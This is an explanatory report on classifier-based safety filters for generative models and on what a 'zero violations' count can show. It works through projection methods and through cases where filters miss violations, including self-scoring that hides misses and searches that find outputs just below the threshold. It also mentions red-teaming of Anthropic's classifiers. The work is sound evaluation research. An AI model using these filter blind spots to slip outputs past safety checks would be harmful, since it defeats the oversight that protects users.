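# What zero violations after filtering can and cannot show about a generative model's safety

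## How a classifier-based filter works and what a zero count reports

A generative model is a program that has learned from many examples to produce new text, images, molecules or movements. Its outputs vary from run to run, and some will be things its developer does not want to release, such as an insult or a recipe for a poison. Many developers therefore place a filter between the model and the user. The filter checks each output and replaces, regenerates or alters those that fail. Developers test the filtered system by running it on a set of prompts and counting the bad outputs that still get through, and some developers report a count of zero.

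Some people take a zero count to mean only that the filter ran as designed, while others take it to mean that the system is safe. Distinguishing these readings requires some familiarity with the parts of the system.

### From prompt to released output

A user sends a prompt, and the generative model, or generator, produces a candidate output. A classifier (a second model, usually much smaller) then gives the candidate a score, typically between 0 and 1, that rises with the estimated chance of harm. The developer sets a threshold τ in advance. Under the rule in *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026), an output y with score t(y) passes if t(y) is below τ, and otherwise the user gets a refusal.

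The direction of a threshold is easy to get wrong. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "mild" filter that replaces outputs scoring 0.5 or more and a "strict" one that replaces outputs scoring 0.8 or more. As described, the strict filter lets more outputs through than the mild one.

An output that fails the check goes to projection, which here means any step that turns a rejected output into one the classifier accepts. Refusal is the crudest form. Google notes in its developer guidance that most popular chatbots handle blocked content with canned answers. The system can also generate a new output or edit the rejected one. In the strict mathematical sense, projection means moving to the nearest accepted output, and some researchers build this step into generation. If projection fails, a well-designed system returns a fallback, a fixed output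 that the developer already knows is permitted.

The result of these steps is the released output. A test adds a scorer, which counts residual violations, meaning outputs that pass the filter but still break the policy. The scorer can be a person, a program with fixed rules, another model, or the filter's own classifier. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails*, the same classifier triggers the refusals and supplies the safety metrics.

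### Why developers filter, and where

The main attraction of a filter is that the developer can change it without changing the generator. Ball and Haupt point out that separating the two leaves the generator broadly capable and lets the developer update the filter as policies change. The alternative is to train the policy into the generator. Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) observe in *SGM* that each new requirement then often means costly retraining, which is especially hard for an organisation that uses someone else's model and has no access to the original training process. For example, a hospital may want its medical model to ignore non-medical questions, and a school platform may close certain topics to students but not to teachers.

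Developers who do not want to train a classifier can use an existing one. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety called the Columbia Convening, compares a range of them, including ShieldGemma and NeMo Guardrails. Filters can also screen output other than text. *CSF* (2026) adds one to four models that generate movement, without retraining them. Its rules cover six concepts, such as violently striking a child or kicking an animal, and contrast them with harmless actions such as striking training equipment.

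Large commercial systems rely on filters too. The May 2025 safeguards plan from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, included real-time classifier guards. In 2026, classifiers run on every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Because screening everything with a strong classifier takes a lot of compute, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage system. A probe of the generator's internal activations, which needs little compute, screens all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a more powerful classifier.

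Anthropic uses the word "fallback" more loosely than the definition above. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a biology classifier fires on a request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. That may be a sensible design, but Opus 5 then writes a new answer, and nobody can know in advance that this answer is permitted, as a developer can with a fixed refusal. In this report's terms, this is redrawing from a different generator.

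### The policy and the classifier's approximation of it

A policy is a rule about which outputs are permitted, interpreted as its writers intended. The compliant set, P, contains every output the policy actually permits. The accepted set, C, contains every output whose classifier score stays within the threshold. A computer can check whether an output belongs to C by running the classifier and comparing the score with the threshold, but for most policies worth having, no such procedure exists for P.

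Toxicity is the standard case. *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation* (2025) claims perfect constraint satisfaction on toxic text, and explains that the constraint had to be a learned score because there is no explicit model of toxicity in general text. The developers trained a substitute and enforced that. C therefore approximates P, and each set can contain outputs that the other does not.

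Suppose a generator produces 10,000 raw outputs, 100 of which break the policy. The classifier sorts the outputs as follows.

| | Accepted (inside C) | Rejected (outside C) |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant (inside P) | Released, rightly: 9,702 | False block: 198 |
| Violating (outside P) | Miss: 5 | Stopped, rightly: 95 |

The miss rate is the share of violating outputs that the classifier accepts, here 5 out of 100, or 5%. The false-block rate is the share of compliant outputs that it rejects, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. These are also called the false negative rate and the false positive rate, as in *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for filter models. Both rates depend on the mixture of outputs the classifier sorts, so a classifier with a 5% miss rate on one mixture may do much worse on another. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, defines them relative to a particular distribution of cases.

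Neither number is the rate of violations among the released outputs. If the system replaces all 293 rejected outputs with refusals, 5 of the 10,000 released outputs are residual violations, or one in 2,000. If the generator broke the policy ten times as often and the miss rate stayed at 5%, the residual rate would be ten times as high. A test of 1,000 outputs from the original system would find no violations more often than not.

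A developer can always lower the miss rate by rejecting more. A filter that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero and a false-block rate of 100%. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on the actions of AI agents, addresses the objection that a filter might lower any violation rate merely by keeping the agent from acting. It therefore reports safe completion, the share of runs in which the agent finishes its task and commits no violation that the checks cover.

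Some developers deliberately accept many false blocks. Anthropic warns users of Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 to expect high fallback rates in offensive cybersecurity, and currently does not recommend these models for professional biology research. Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* reports that Anthropic observed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. The headline describes this as a drop in false positives, but the number of blocks can fall because the classifier makes fewer false blocks, misses more content it should block, or both.

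### A thousand outputs and no violations

A developer might run 1,000 prompts through a text generator with a toxicity filter, collect one released output for each prompt, and report zero violations.

Cardei, Christopher and colleagues (2025) report an experiment close to this in *Constrained Discrete Diffusion*. They used a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage at once, whereas most language models write word by word. They had the model continue sentence openings that already had high toxicity scores, and evaluated 1,000 samples using a classifier they had trained on a public collection of toxic comments. Without projection, 32.1% of samples exceeded a toxicity threshold of 0.25 and 17.2% exceeded a threshold of 0.75. With projection, the figure was 0.0% at every threshold they tried.

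The drop from 32.1% to 17.2% occurred because the researchers moved the threshold, not because the model became more polite. Moving the threshold enlarged C, so fewer outputs fell outside it, while P stayed the same. A "violation" in this count is therefore any output outside C, whether or not people would object to the text.

When a developer reports "zero violations", a reader may take it to mean any of the following:

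1. Every released output lies in C.
2. The scorer found no violation of P in this sample.
3. The rate of violations in real use is low.
4. No violation can occur.

The claim that every released output lies in C is about software, and the evidence for it is in the program: whether the final text has to pass the check before release, what happens when projection runs out of attempts, and whether the fallback itself lies in C. Someone who can answer these questions needs the 1,000 outputs mainly to catch bugs. The zero count is real, but the design largely determined it before the test began. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that translates plain-language requirements into a formal engineering notation and refines each draft against a conformance check. All 604 test cases ended with zero errors, and the paper openly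 notes that the absence of failures is consistent with the structure of the loop.

The claim that the scorer found no violation of P needs different evidence, because the scorer now has to judge the outputs against the policy. If the filter's own classifier does the counting, the five misses in the table above count as compliant, and the result is zero regardless of what the text contains. A separate scorer helps only to the extent of its sensitivity, the share of real violations it detects. Sensitivity is hard to measure because someone has to know which outputs are real violations. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* gives a figure of 78% for a monitoring system on Claude Fable 5, but that figure was measured against a more resource-intensive classifier, so it leaves out any harmful conversations that classifier missed.

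A reader also has to know what the scorer was looking for. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, stresses that the scoring rule defines the event that a test counts, so a stricter judge produces a higher rate from the same model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break a system. No attack drew out answers to all eight target questions that were comparable in detail to an undefended model's. Under this demanding definition, an attack that got seven of the eight answers would not have counted as a breach.

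A claim that violations are rare in use covers millions of outputs outside the sample, even if a perfect scorer has read all 1,000 sampled outputs. Supporting that claim requires enough independent trials to give a useful upper confidence bound (the highest failure rate that the result does not rule out at a stated confidence) and test inputs that resemble the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs the system receives in real use. Kaur adds that the good behaviour should carry over to requests worded differently from those in the test. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, draws a suitably limited conclusion from a zero count. Its test recorded no false alarms among 20 components, and it concludes that the rate is below about 14% under that way of sampling. It expressly does not infer that the evaluator never makes such errors, or that the result applies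 to kinds of component that the evaluator has not been tested on.

A single remaining violation disproves the claim that violations are impossible, but no number of clean outputs can prove it. Proving it requires showing that everything in C also lies in P and that the system releases nothing outside C. This is possible for some policies. Ray gives the example of an assistant that may send each recipient no more than a fixed sum per day, a rule that a program can enforce by adding up the transfers. The same assistant must never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list, and enforcing that rule depends on a fallible judgement about whether a text contains personal data. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) draws a similar distinction between a verifier's guarantee, which is exact within the domain for which it holds, and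 a classifier's, which is only probable.

The toxicity filter is fallible. Proving that it never misses toxic text would require a definition of toxicity that nobody has, and the proof would have to cover every text the generator could produce. The exception is a filter that accepts so few texts that a person can read them all, such as a short list of canned answers.

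## Projecting outputs onto the accepted set, and what this ensures by construction

Refusal, redrawing and alteration can each reduce the number of released outputs outside the accepted set C to zero. They differ in how much computation they need and in what the user receives, and only some designs let anyone prove in advance that the number will be zero.

### Refusing and redrawing

Replacing every rejected output with a refusal takes the least computation: one draw from the generator and one run of the classifier. It also cannot get stuck. But when the classifier wrongly rejects an output, the user loses the whole answer.

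With redrawing, also called rejection sampling, the system runs the generator until the classifier accepts an output. If a share *a* of the generator's outputs lies in C, this takes 1/*a* draws on average, which is practical when *a* is 0.97 but not when it is one in a million. Real systems therefore cap the number of draws, so the result also depends on what the system does when it reaches the cap. *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) compared filters for a simulated robot arm that had to take a cube from a shelf, among obstacles absent from its training. Redrawing up to 100 times raised the number of model calls per run from 240 to 8,745, and the arm still collided in 38.7% of runs. The method had no fallback when every draw failed.

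Redrawing also gives the classifier more chances to miss a violation. Suppose 99% of the generator's drafts for some prompt violate the policy, and the classifier from the earlier table keeps its 5% miss rate and 2% false-block rate on that prompt. Out of 10,000 drafts, it would accept 495 violating ones and 98 compliant ones. A system that refuses after one rejection would release a violation about 5% of the time. A system that redraws until a draft passes would release one about 83% of the time, because 495 of the 593 accepted drafts are violations. If the same classifier is used to check the released outputs, both systems will show zero violations.

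### A final check and a fallback

Whatever the projection method, the system can run each new candidate through the classifier again, up to a fixed number of attempts, and if none passes, release a fallback whose score the developer has already checked. Every output has then either passed the check or is the fallback, so every output lies in C. This guarantee doesn't depend on the generator, the prompts, or the quality of the classifier, and would hold even if the classifier scored texts at random, as long as each text's score stayed the same.

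A test scored by the same classifier can then only reveal bugs, and ordinary prompts are a poor way to find them. If the fallback runs once in 10,000 prompts, a test of 1,000 prompts has less than a 10% chance of triggering it. It is quicker to replace the generator with a stub that always returns text the classifier rejects, and check what the system outputs.

The proof holds only if the classifier always gives the same text the same score, which an unannounced update to the classifier can change. The developer must also have checked the fallback in the form the classifier will see. Some classifiers score the prompt and response together, so a polite refusal to a vile prompt may score above τ.

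### Moving to the nearest accepted output

Refusing and redrawing both throw the draft away. Projection in the strict sense keeps as much of it as possible. Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024), in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*, define it as a minimisation:

proj(x) = argmin ‖y − x‖², over all y in C

Here x is the draft, y ranges over the accepted outputs, and ‖y − x‖² is the squared straight-line distance between them. If C is a ball of radius 1 and the draft lies at distance 3 from the centre, projection moves it straight toward the centre until it is at distance 1. A draft already inside the ball stays where it is.

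A corrected draft therefore ends up on the boundary of C. When a classifier defines C, the boundary is where the score equals τ, so strict projection returns the least altered output that the classifier accepts. The developer measured the classifier's miss rate on the generator's unaided outputs, and that rate may not hold for outputs that a search has picked because they just pass. An attacker looking for unsafe outputs that the classifier accepts would run much the same search.

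Christopher, Baek and Fioretto apply the projection inside a diffusion model. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step it moves the sample in the direction that makes it more probable under the training data, and adds a little fresh noise. Their method, Projected Diffusion Models, wraps every step in a projection:

x_new = proj( x + γ·s(x) + √(2γ)·ε )

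In this formula s(x) is the model's estimate of the direction of increasing probability, γ is the step size, and ε is random noise.

Only the last projection decides whether the finished sample lies in C. The earlier ones improve quality because the model can keep refining the sample after each correction, whereas a single correction at the end distorts a finished sample. In one experiment, researchers trained a video model on objects falling under Earth's gravity and then required the motion to follow the Moon's. Projection at every step put the object exactly where the equations required and kept the images clean. With Earth's gravity, a single correction at the end also placed the object accurately, but it visibly damaged the picture. No training clip satisfied the Moon constraint, so that result also shows that a zero violation count depends little on what the generator has learned.

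### Why convexity matters

The feasibility guarantee for Projected Diffusion Models covers convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. In a closed convex set, every draft has exactly one nearest point, and a solver that keeps moving downhill will approach it. Without convexity, a draft can have several nearest points, or the solver can get stuck outside C where every small move is uphill.

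Planning a path around obstacles is a typical non-convex problem. A path can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the average of those two paths runs into it. Christopher and colleagues tested their method on two such maps and found a collision-free path on the first attempt in 100% of cases. A conventional diffusion planner did so in 77.1% and 53.3% of cases, and a single projection after sampling did no better than leaving the output uncorrected. The 100% is a good experimental result, but the guarantee does not cover it.

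A neural classifier's accepted set is in general not convex either. For it to be convex at every threshold, the score at any point between two outputs must never exceed the higher of their two scores, and ordinary classifier training doesn't ensure this. For example, suppose a language model has two words left to choose. The first is "pond" or "soap", the second is "scum" or "water", and the classifier rejects only "pond scum". Let p be the probability the model gives to "pond" and q the probability it gives to "scum". The system prints the more likely word in each position, so it prints "pond scum" when p and q both exceed ½.

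The points p = 0.9, q = 0.2 and p = 0.2, q = 0.9 give "pond water" and "soap scum", which both pass. Halfway between them, at p = q = 0.55, the system prints "pond scum", which fails. Any classifier that rejects a combination of words but neither word alone creates this kind of notch in the accepted set.

### The algorithm of Constrained Discrete Diffusion

Cardei and colleagues had to work with exactly this kind of set. Their Constrained Discrete Diffusion, the system with the 0.0% toxicity count, holds a probability for every word in the vocabulary at every position of the text. (Strictly these are tokens, which may be parts of words.) Straight-line distance is a poor measure for probabilities, so the projection uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

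x_new = argmin D(x′ ‖ y), over all y whose decoded text lies in C

Here x′ is the probabilities after a denoising step, and "decoded" means taking the most likely word at each position. The divergence between two distributions is D(p ‖ q) = Σ p·log(p/q), which is zero when they agree and grows as q becomes a worse substitute for p. In the two-word example, moving a 60–40 split to 50–50, where the most likely word can change, gives a divergence of about 0.02, compared with about 0.37 for a 90–10 split. The projection therefore tends to change words that were only slightly more likely than their alternatives.

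A computer would normally solve such a problem by following gradients, but decoding gets in the way. A small change in the probabilities usually leaves the likeliest word the same, so the classifier's score does not move and there is no slope to follow. The researchers get round this with a Gumbel-Softmax relaxation. It replaces the hard choice of a word with a weighting proportional to

exp( (log x(v) + ξ) / T )

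for each word v, where ξ is random noise and T is a temperature. Leaving the noise aside, a temperature of 0.1 turns a 60–40 preference into about 98–2. The classifier then scores a mixture that is close to one definite text but still varies smoothly.

The constraint enters as a penalty. Let Δg be the amount by which the toxicity score exceeds the threshold, or zero if it does not exceed it. The solver minimises

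D(x′ ‖ y) + λ·Δg + (μ/2)·Δg²

This is an augmented Lagrangian, a standard device that turns a constraint into a price. In the toxicity experiment λ starts at 0 and μ at 1, and each round goes as follows:

1. Take ten gradient steps on y, using the relaxed text.
2. Decode y, measure its excess Δg, and add μ·Δg to λ.
3. Multiply μ by a factor α greater than 1, up to a maximum.

Suppose the text scores 0.65 against a threshold of 0.25, an excess of 0.40. The penalty starts at 0.08. If the ten gradient steps don't reduce the excess, λ rises to 0.40 and, with α = 2, the penalty for the same excess becomes 0.32. The penalty keeps growing while the violation persists, until the solver changes some of the words. The process runs for at most 1,000 rounds.

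The published pseudocode appears to contain a misprint. Its loop runs "while Δg(y*) < δ", where y* is the decoded text, Δg measures the violation, and δ is a tolerance. As printed, a badly violating draft would skip the loop and come out unchanged, while an acceptable one would enter it and never leave. Code that followed this line could not have produced the reported zero violations, so the actual program presumably reverses the inequality. Even then, the loop stops once the violation falls to δ, so unless δ is zero, the final text can still be slightly above the threshold.

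### What the convergence theorem proves

Cardei and colleagues also prove a theorem about their method. In slightly simplified notation, it bounds the distance to C from one step to the next:

D(next x′, C) ≤ (1 − α)·D(x′, C) + α²G²

Here α is proportional to the step size (it is not the multiplier in the solver), and G is an upper bound on the size of the model's gradients. The first term shrinks the distance, and the second adds some back. With α held constant, the bound stops falling at αG². Smaller steps lower that floor, but no finite number of steps brings the bound to zero.

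The theorem also concerns x′, the sample *before* projection, and its proof assumes that the projection lands in C. A gradient solver on a non-convex problem may fail to reach C, so the theorem does not rule out released text that violates the threshold.

The theorem also requires C to be prox-regular, which means roughly that every point close enough to C has a single nearest point in it. This is weaker than convexity and allows gentle inward curves, but it does not allow the notch in the "pond scum" example. At p = q = 0.51, lowering p to ½ and lowering q to ½ are equally short ways into C, and the same is true of any draft with p = q above ½, however close it lies to the corner. Sets defined by learned toxicity scores over long passages are harder to picture, and they may not be prox-regular either.

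The remaining evidence is empirical, and it is favourable. The researchers tried 36 combinations of solver settings on the same 200 samples, and all 7,200 outputs met the threshold, though the runs were not independent. With the settings chosen for the main toxicity experiment, the median output took about 12 seconds and the mean was about 259, so a minority of difficult drafts used most of the computing time. Drafts like these might reach the cap on rounds, and the printed algorithm returns its current result when the loop ends, whether or not it meets the threshold. Checking the final result and refusing to return it if it fails would add almost no computation and would guarantee that every returned output is in C.

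Cardei and colleagues use exact programs for some other constraints, which makes the projection more reliable. To generate molecules that are not in a database, the system searches candidate sequences in order of increasing cost and stops only when it finds one the database lacks. To answer how many times a letter occurs in a word, an external program counts the letters and gives the correct number the highest probability. In both tasks, C is defined from the policy without a learned model. But the usual score for how easy a molecule is to synthesise has no gradient, so the researchers trained a network to imitate it and used that network for the projection. Being in the network's accepted set does not prove that a molecule meets the constraint under the original score, so agreement between the two has to be measured.

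### Accepted but useless outputs

Projection can ruin an output while making it satisfy a constraint, as Christopher, Seamann and colleagues (2025) show in *Constrained Diffusion for Protein Design with Hard Structural Constraints*. They used Projected Diffusion Models to design protein backbones that had to fit inside a box and stay out of a cone-shaped region within it. Besides these global constraints, a real protein must satisfy local ones, such as those on the lengths and angles of the bonds between neighbouring atoms.

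When the researchers imposed only the global constraint, 100% of the samples satisfied it, but 0% were realistic. The projection had crowded atoms against the edges of the box and the surface of the cone, as expected from a method that moves each violating atom to the nearest permitted point. When the researchers also imposed the local constraints, the projection did not converge for any sample at any step.

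They attribute the problem to projecting too early. At the start of sampling the draft is nearly pure noise, and projecting it onto a complicated non-convex set can trap it in a poor region for the rest of the process. At each step, their method has the model predict the finished structure, corrects that prediction, and then adds noise back. On the same task, 100% of samples satisfied the constraints and 97.8% were realistic. On a harder task, in which a new piece of protein had to form bonds with a given peptide, 100% again satisfied the constraints, but only 21.0% of the designs were usable.

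The theory behind this method has limits much like those of Constrained Discrete Diffusion. The correction is a penalty with weight λ, and the theorem bounds the remaining distance to C by the original distance divided by √(2λη), where η sets how far the correction may depart from the model's prediction. With λη = 50, up to a tenth of the original distance may remain. The bound reaches zero only when λ is infinite. The researchers set λ to infinity at the last step, where the correction either projects exactly onto C or does nothing. Christopher and colleagues acknowledge that protein constraints may not be prox-regular, and that the support for the method is then empirical.

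Bhattacharya and colleagues use a similar idea for robots in CS-Pi, which generates a short sequence of motions, called a chunk, and projects it onto the collision-free set. It then mixes noise into the projected chunk, rather than executing it, and runs the generator again from there, repeating this until a generated chunk is safe without projection. The projected chunk gets a weight of k/(k + δ) in the mixture, where δ is the distance the projection moved the chunk and k is a constant. The further a chunk was from the collision-free set, the closer the generator therefore comes to starting over. If no chunk is safe after a set number of rounds, CS-Pi projects a final time and outputs the result.

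On a real robot arm, the researchers logged 1,879 chunks over 20 trials in two obstacle layouts. The first draft was safe for 73.9% of the chunks, and the loop found a safe one for another 21.2%. The final projection was needed for the remaining 91 chunks, or 4.8% (2.3% in one layout and 6.2% in the other). Those chunks had a median log-likelihood of −518.0, where a higher number means a motion more typical of the generator. The median was −469.1 for the chunks that did not need the final projection, and −473.2 for a simpler method that projects every unsafe draft once and executes the result. The comparison with the simpler method is a little unfair, because the 91 chunks are the hardest cases and its figure includes easy ones. But the generator's original drafts for those chunks were quite ordinary, so the researchers attribute the drop to the projection.

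In a smaller experiment, the right answer could be computed exactly. The generator favoured two clusters of outputs, and a constraint blocked one of them completely. A sensible filter should then produce outputs from the other cluster. Of 241 drafts in the blocked cluster, redrawing moved 92.5% to the other one and CS-Pi moved 85.9%. Plain projection moved none, leaving them at the edge of the blocked region, where the generator would almost never produce an output. All three methods returned a safe output every time, so a count of violations could not have distinguished them.

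### Barrier functions

Another family of methods avoids looking for the nearest point and steers the sample throughout. The tool is a barrier function h, which is positive inside a permitted region, zero on its edge and negative outside. Let s run from 0, when the sample is noise, to 1, when it is finished. At each moment the sampler adds the smallest correction to the sample's movement that keeps

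dh/ds ≥ −κh

for some positive constant κ. This limits how fast the sample may approach the edge, and at the edge itself, where h is zero, it forbids any further outward movement. Integrating the inequality gives h(s) ≥ h(0)·e^(−κs), so a sample that starts inside can never leave.

A finished output must lie in C, but the initial noise usually does not. A constricting barrier solves this by shrinking the permitted region during sampling, from one wide enough to hold the noise down to C itself. Suppose C is the interval from −1 to 1, and the permitted region extends 5 − 4s on either side of zero, where s runs from 0 at the start of sampling to 1 at the end. The region then shrinks from a half-width of 5 to a half-width of 1. A sample at the boundary has to move inward at a speed of at least 4 to stay inside, and if it stays inside until the end, it finishes in C.

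This proof is valid, but it relies on three assumptions that can fail. First, it assumes that the sample starts inside the walls, and standard Gaussian noise falls outside ±5 about once in 1.7 million draws. Second, it assumes that the sampler can find a correction. If h comes from a classifier whose score is flat near the wall, no small movement changes h, and the inequality may have no solution. Third, it assumes continuous motion, but a computer moves the sample in discrete steps, which can overshoot a curved wall.

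Bhattacharya and colleagues ran two barrier-based samplers alongside CS-Pi. One, SafeDiffuser, reached the goal without a collision in every run of a simple two-dimensional task, but collided in 19.3% of runs on the shelf task. Its developers designed it to certify safety under stated assumptions, so presumably one of those assumptions did not hold on the shelf task.

### Where the construction breaks

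A reviewer can find most of a filter's weak points by reading the code, and should first check whether C is empty. Two rules may contradict each other, as when a length limit leaves no room for a compulsory warning. A classifier that scores the prompt along with the response may reject every possible response to some prompts. Projection then has no accepted output to return, and only a fallback exempt from the check can end the process. In practice, a set that is very hard to reach causes the same problem. In one narrow passage in the CS-Pi experiments, the distance to C fell from 4.1 to 2.9 over successive rounds and then stopped falling. A program can detect such a stall and switch to the fallback immediately.

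A solver can also stop before it reaches the accepted set. The guarantee for CS-Pi's final projection requires that C is not empty and that the projection is exact, but on the real arm the projection was not exact. In the 91 chunks that were projected, the arm still overlapped an obstacle by a median of 9.7 millimetres afterwards, and Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge that the step "does not certify feasibility" in this setting. Many solvers return their best attempt in the same format as a success. The remedy is to rerun the check on the result and ignore the solver's own report.

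Constrained Discrete Diffusion uses the relaxed text for its gradient steps but applies the constraint to the decoded text. A program that checked the relaxed text instead could release violations while recording none. In the "pond scum" example, if p and q are both 0.6, the insult has a probability of 0.36 and the other three phrases have probabilities of 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16. If the classifier gives the insult a score of 1 and the other phrases 0, and the mixture's score is their probability-weighted average, the mixture scores 0.36 and passes a threshold of 0.5. The system then prints "pond scum", which scores 1.

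Changes made after the check can also undo it. The real arm's controller lagged behind its commands and left the arm about 50 millimetres short of each target, so a chunk with no planned collision could still touch something. In text systems, a program that trims an answer to fit a screen may cut off the closing sentence that had brought the score below τ, and one that translates the answer releases a text the classifier has not scored. The check has to run on the exact output that the user will receive.

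## Scoring the filtered outputs: the filter's own classifier or an independent judge

A filter's own classifier finds zero violations among the outputs it has accepted, no matter how often it is wrong, so counting the violations that remain requires a scorer that makes different mistakes.

### Why a classifier cannot count its own misses

Suppose 10% of a generator's raw outputs violate the policy, and the filter's classifier has the same 5% miss rate and 2% false-block rate as before. Of 1,000 raw outputs, 100 violate the policy and 900 comply. The classifier accepts 5 of the violating outputs and 882 of the compliant ones, 887 in all.

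If the system redraws until the classifier accepts something, everything it releases comes from the accepted group. The share of residual violations is then 5/887, or 0.56%, about 6 in every 1,000 released outputs. If the system replaces rejected outputs with refusals, 5 of the 1,000 requests still end in a violation, or 0.5%. In general, with a raw violation rate v, a miss rate m and a false-block rate f, the residual rates are:

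redrawing: v·m / ( v·m + (1 − v)(1 − f) )

refusing: v·m

Even if the classifier missed 50% of violations, its own count would be zero, although about 54 violations would remain in every 1,000 outputs after redrawing.

Even a perfect human reviewer who read 100 outputs of the redrawing system would see no violation 57% of the time (0.9944^100 ≈ 0.57). The reviewer's chance of finding at least one grows with the number of outputs read and exceeds 99% at 1,000, whereas the classifier would find none even in a million.

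Watching how often the filter blocks does not help either, because a violation wrongly judged "safe" joins the passed traffic without changing the number of blocks, as Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification*. They trained small probes on the internal activations of three existing safety classifiers to estimate when a verdict conflicts with the developer's own policy. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, the probes caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe content that the classifiers had missed. The activations therefore contained information about many of the misses, but extracting it required outside labels, which came from GPT-5-Nano, a language model that applied the written policy.

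### What counted as a violation in Constrained Discrete Diffusion

Cardei and colleagues report zero violations in five tests of their method. The table compares their projected system with the same kind of diffusion model without projection, using the strictest threshold for the projected system where a test had several. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under another language model, so a lower number means more predictable text.

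| Test | What counts as a violation | Without projection | With projection | Change in the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | GPT-Neo toxicity score above 0.25 | 32.1% | 0.0% | Mean perplexity 46.72 → 61.55 |
| Ease of synthesis | External program's score above 3.0 | 89.4% | 0.0% | Valid molecules 895 → 353 |
| Novelty | Molecule already in the database | 61.45% | 0.00% | Valid and new molecules 345 → 511 |
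| Counting letters | Wrong number | 54.5% | 0.0% | Perplexity 16.9 → 17.9 |
| Word position | Required word in the wrong place | 97.5% | 0.0% | Perplexity 21.9 → 26.6 |

In the last three tests, an exact program decides whether an output complies, so using the same check to enforce the rule and count the violations does no harm.

For toxicity, however, the same learned classifier both guides the projection and counts the violations. The researchers built it by fine-tuning the 1.3-billion-parameter language model GPT-Neo on the Jigsaw collection of toxic comments. They merged the collection's labels, such as "insult" and "severe toxic", into a single toxic-or-not label.

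The paper names no second toxicity scorer. It uses another language model, Gemma-3-27B, as a judge, but only of each text's fluency and coherence. The 0.0% is therefore good evidence that the projection worked as intended on the 1,000 sampled texts, but it doesn't indicate how many of them a person would call toxic.

It also makes the comparison with other methods uneven. Between 13.1% and 34.9% of samples from three models without any toxicity control exceeded the thresholds of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. PPLM and FUDGE, two older methods that steer GPT-2 away from toxic text, left 16.1% and about 31% of samples above 0.25. Each steers with its own smaller classifier, also trained on Jigsaw data, but is scored by GPT-Neo, while Constrained Discrete Diffusion is scored by the same classifier it steers with.

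The researchers tried FUDGE at nine steering strengths. From the weakest to the strongest, mean perplexity rose from 20.34 to 81.84, so the steering clearly changed the text, but the share of outputs scoring above 0.25 fell only from 33.5% to 30.6%. Without steering, GPT-2's share was 33.2%. Steering hard against one classifier barely affected the scores from another trained on the same data. FUDGE's classifier may have been weak, since it has to judge unfinished sentences. Even so, a low score from the filter's classifier doesn't guarantee a low score from another scorer.

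Projection also made the text less predictable. At the strictest threshold, mean perplexity rose by 32% but the median rose by only 14%, from 39.75 to 45.42, which suggests that a minority of texts became much less predictable. The Gemma judge scored the projected texts no lower for coherence, giving them 20.16 out of 100 and the unprojected ones 20.02, compared with 42.68 for GPT-2 and 57.10 for Llama 3.2. Both versions of the diffusion model scored low, and a toxicity classifier trained on human-written comments may be less reliable on text this disjointed.

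The synthesis test gives better evidence because an external program assessed the finished molecules. The projection itself relied on a GPT-2 model's approximation of the usual score, which a program called RDKit computes. The external program found no violations at any of four thresholds from 3.0 to 4.5. If the projection had exploited errors in the approximation, the external program would have rejected some molecules that the GPT-2 model accepted.

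The external check also has limits. The imitation learned from RDKit's scores, so if the external program works similarly, both could accept a molecule that no chemist can make. The violation rate also covers only valid molecules, and at the strictest threshold projection cut their number from 895 to 353. Projection still helped, because only about 95 of the unprojected model's 895 valid molecules met that threshold. A model steered with FUDGE produced about 822 valid molecules that met it, but only 6 of them were new, compared with 36 for the projected model.

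### MuCoLa and the Perspective API

MuCoLa, an older system, shows what an outside scorer can find. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022) introduced it in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*. It starts from a passage of random words and repeatedly adjusts all of them at once, with some random noise, to make the passage more probable under a language model and, where needed, less toxic according to a classifier. The researchers required a toxicity probability below 0.01, far below the 0.25 limit in the Constrained Discrete Diffusion test, though scores from different classifiers aren't directly comparable.

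They then measured toxicity with the Perspective API, an online scoring service that was not used during generation. They produced 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts. At least one of the 25 scored above 0.5 for 8.8% of the prompts, compared with 52.0% without the constraint.

MuCoLa therefore helped a great deal, but Perspective still scored at least 880 of its 250,000 continuations (0.35%) as toxic. Some of these may come from runs that never met the constraint, since the search stopped after at most 250 adjustments. A developer who had added a final check with the constraint classifier, and counted violations with the same classifier, would have reported zero.

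Perspective also makes mistakes, so 0.35% is not the true rate either, but scoring the outputs with Perspective could have shown that the system performed badly.

### How projection can raise the miss rate

The miss rate on a generator's unaided outputs may be too low a figure for the outputs that projection selects or changes.

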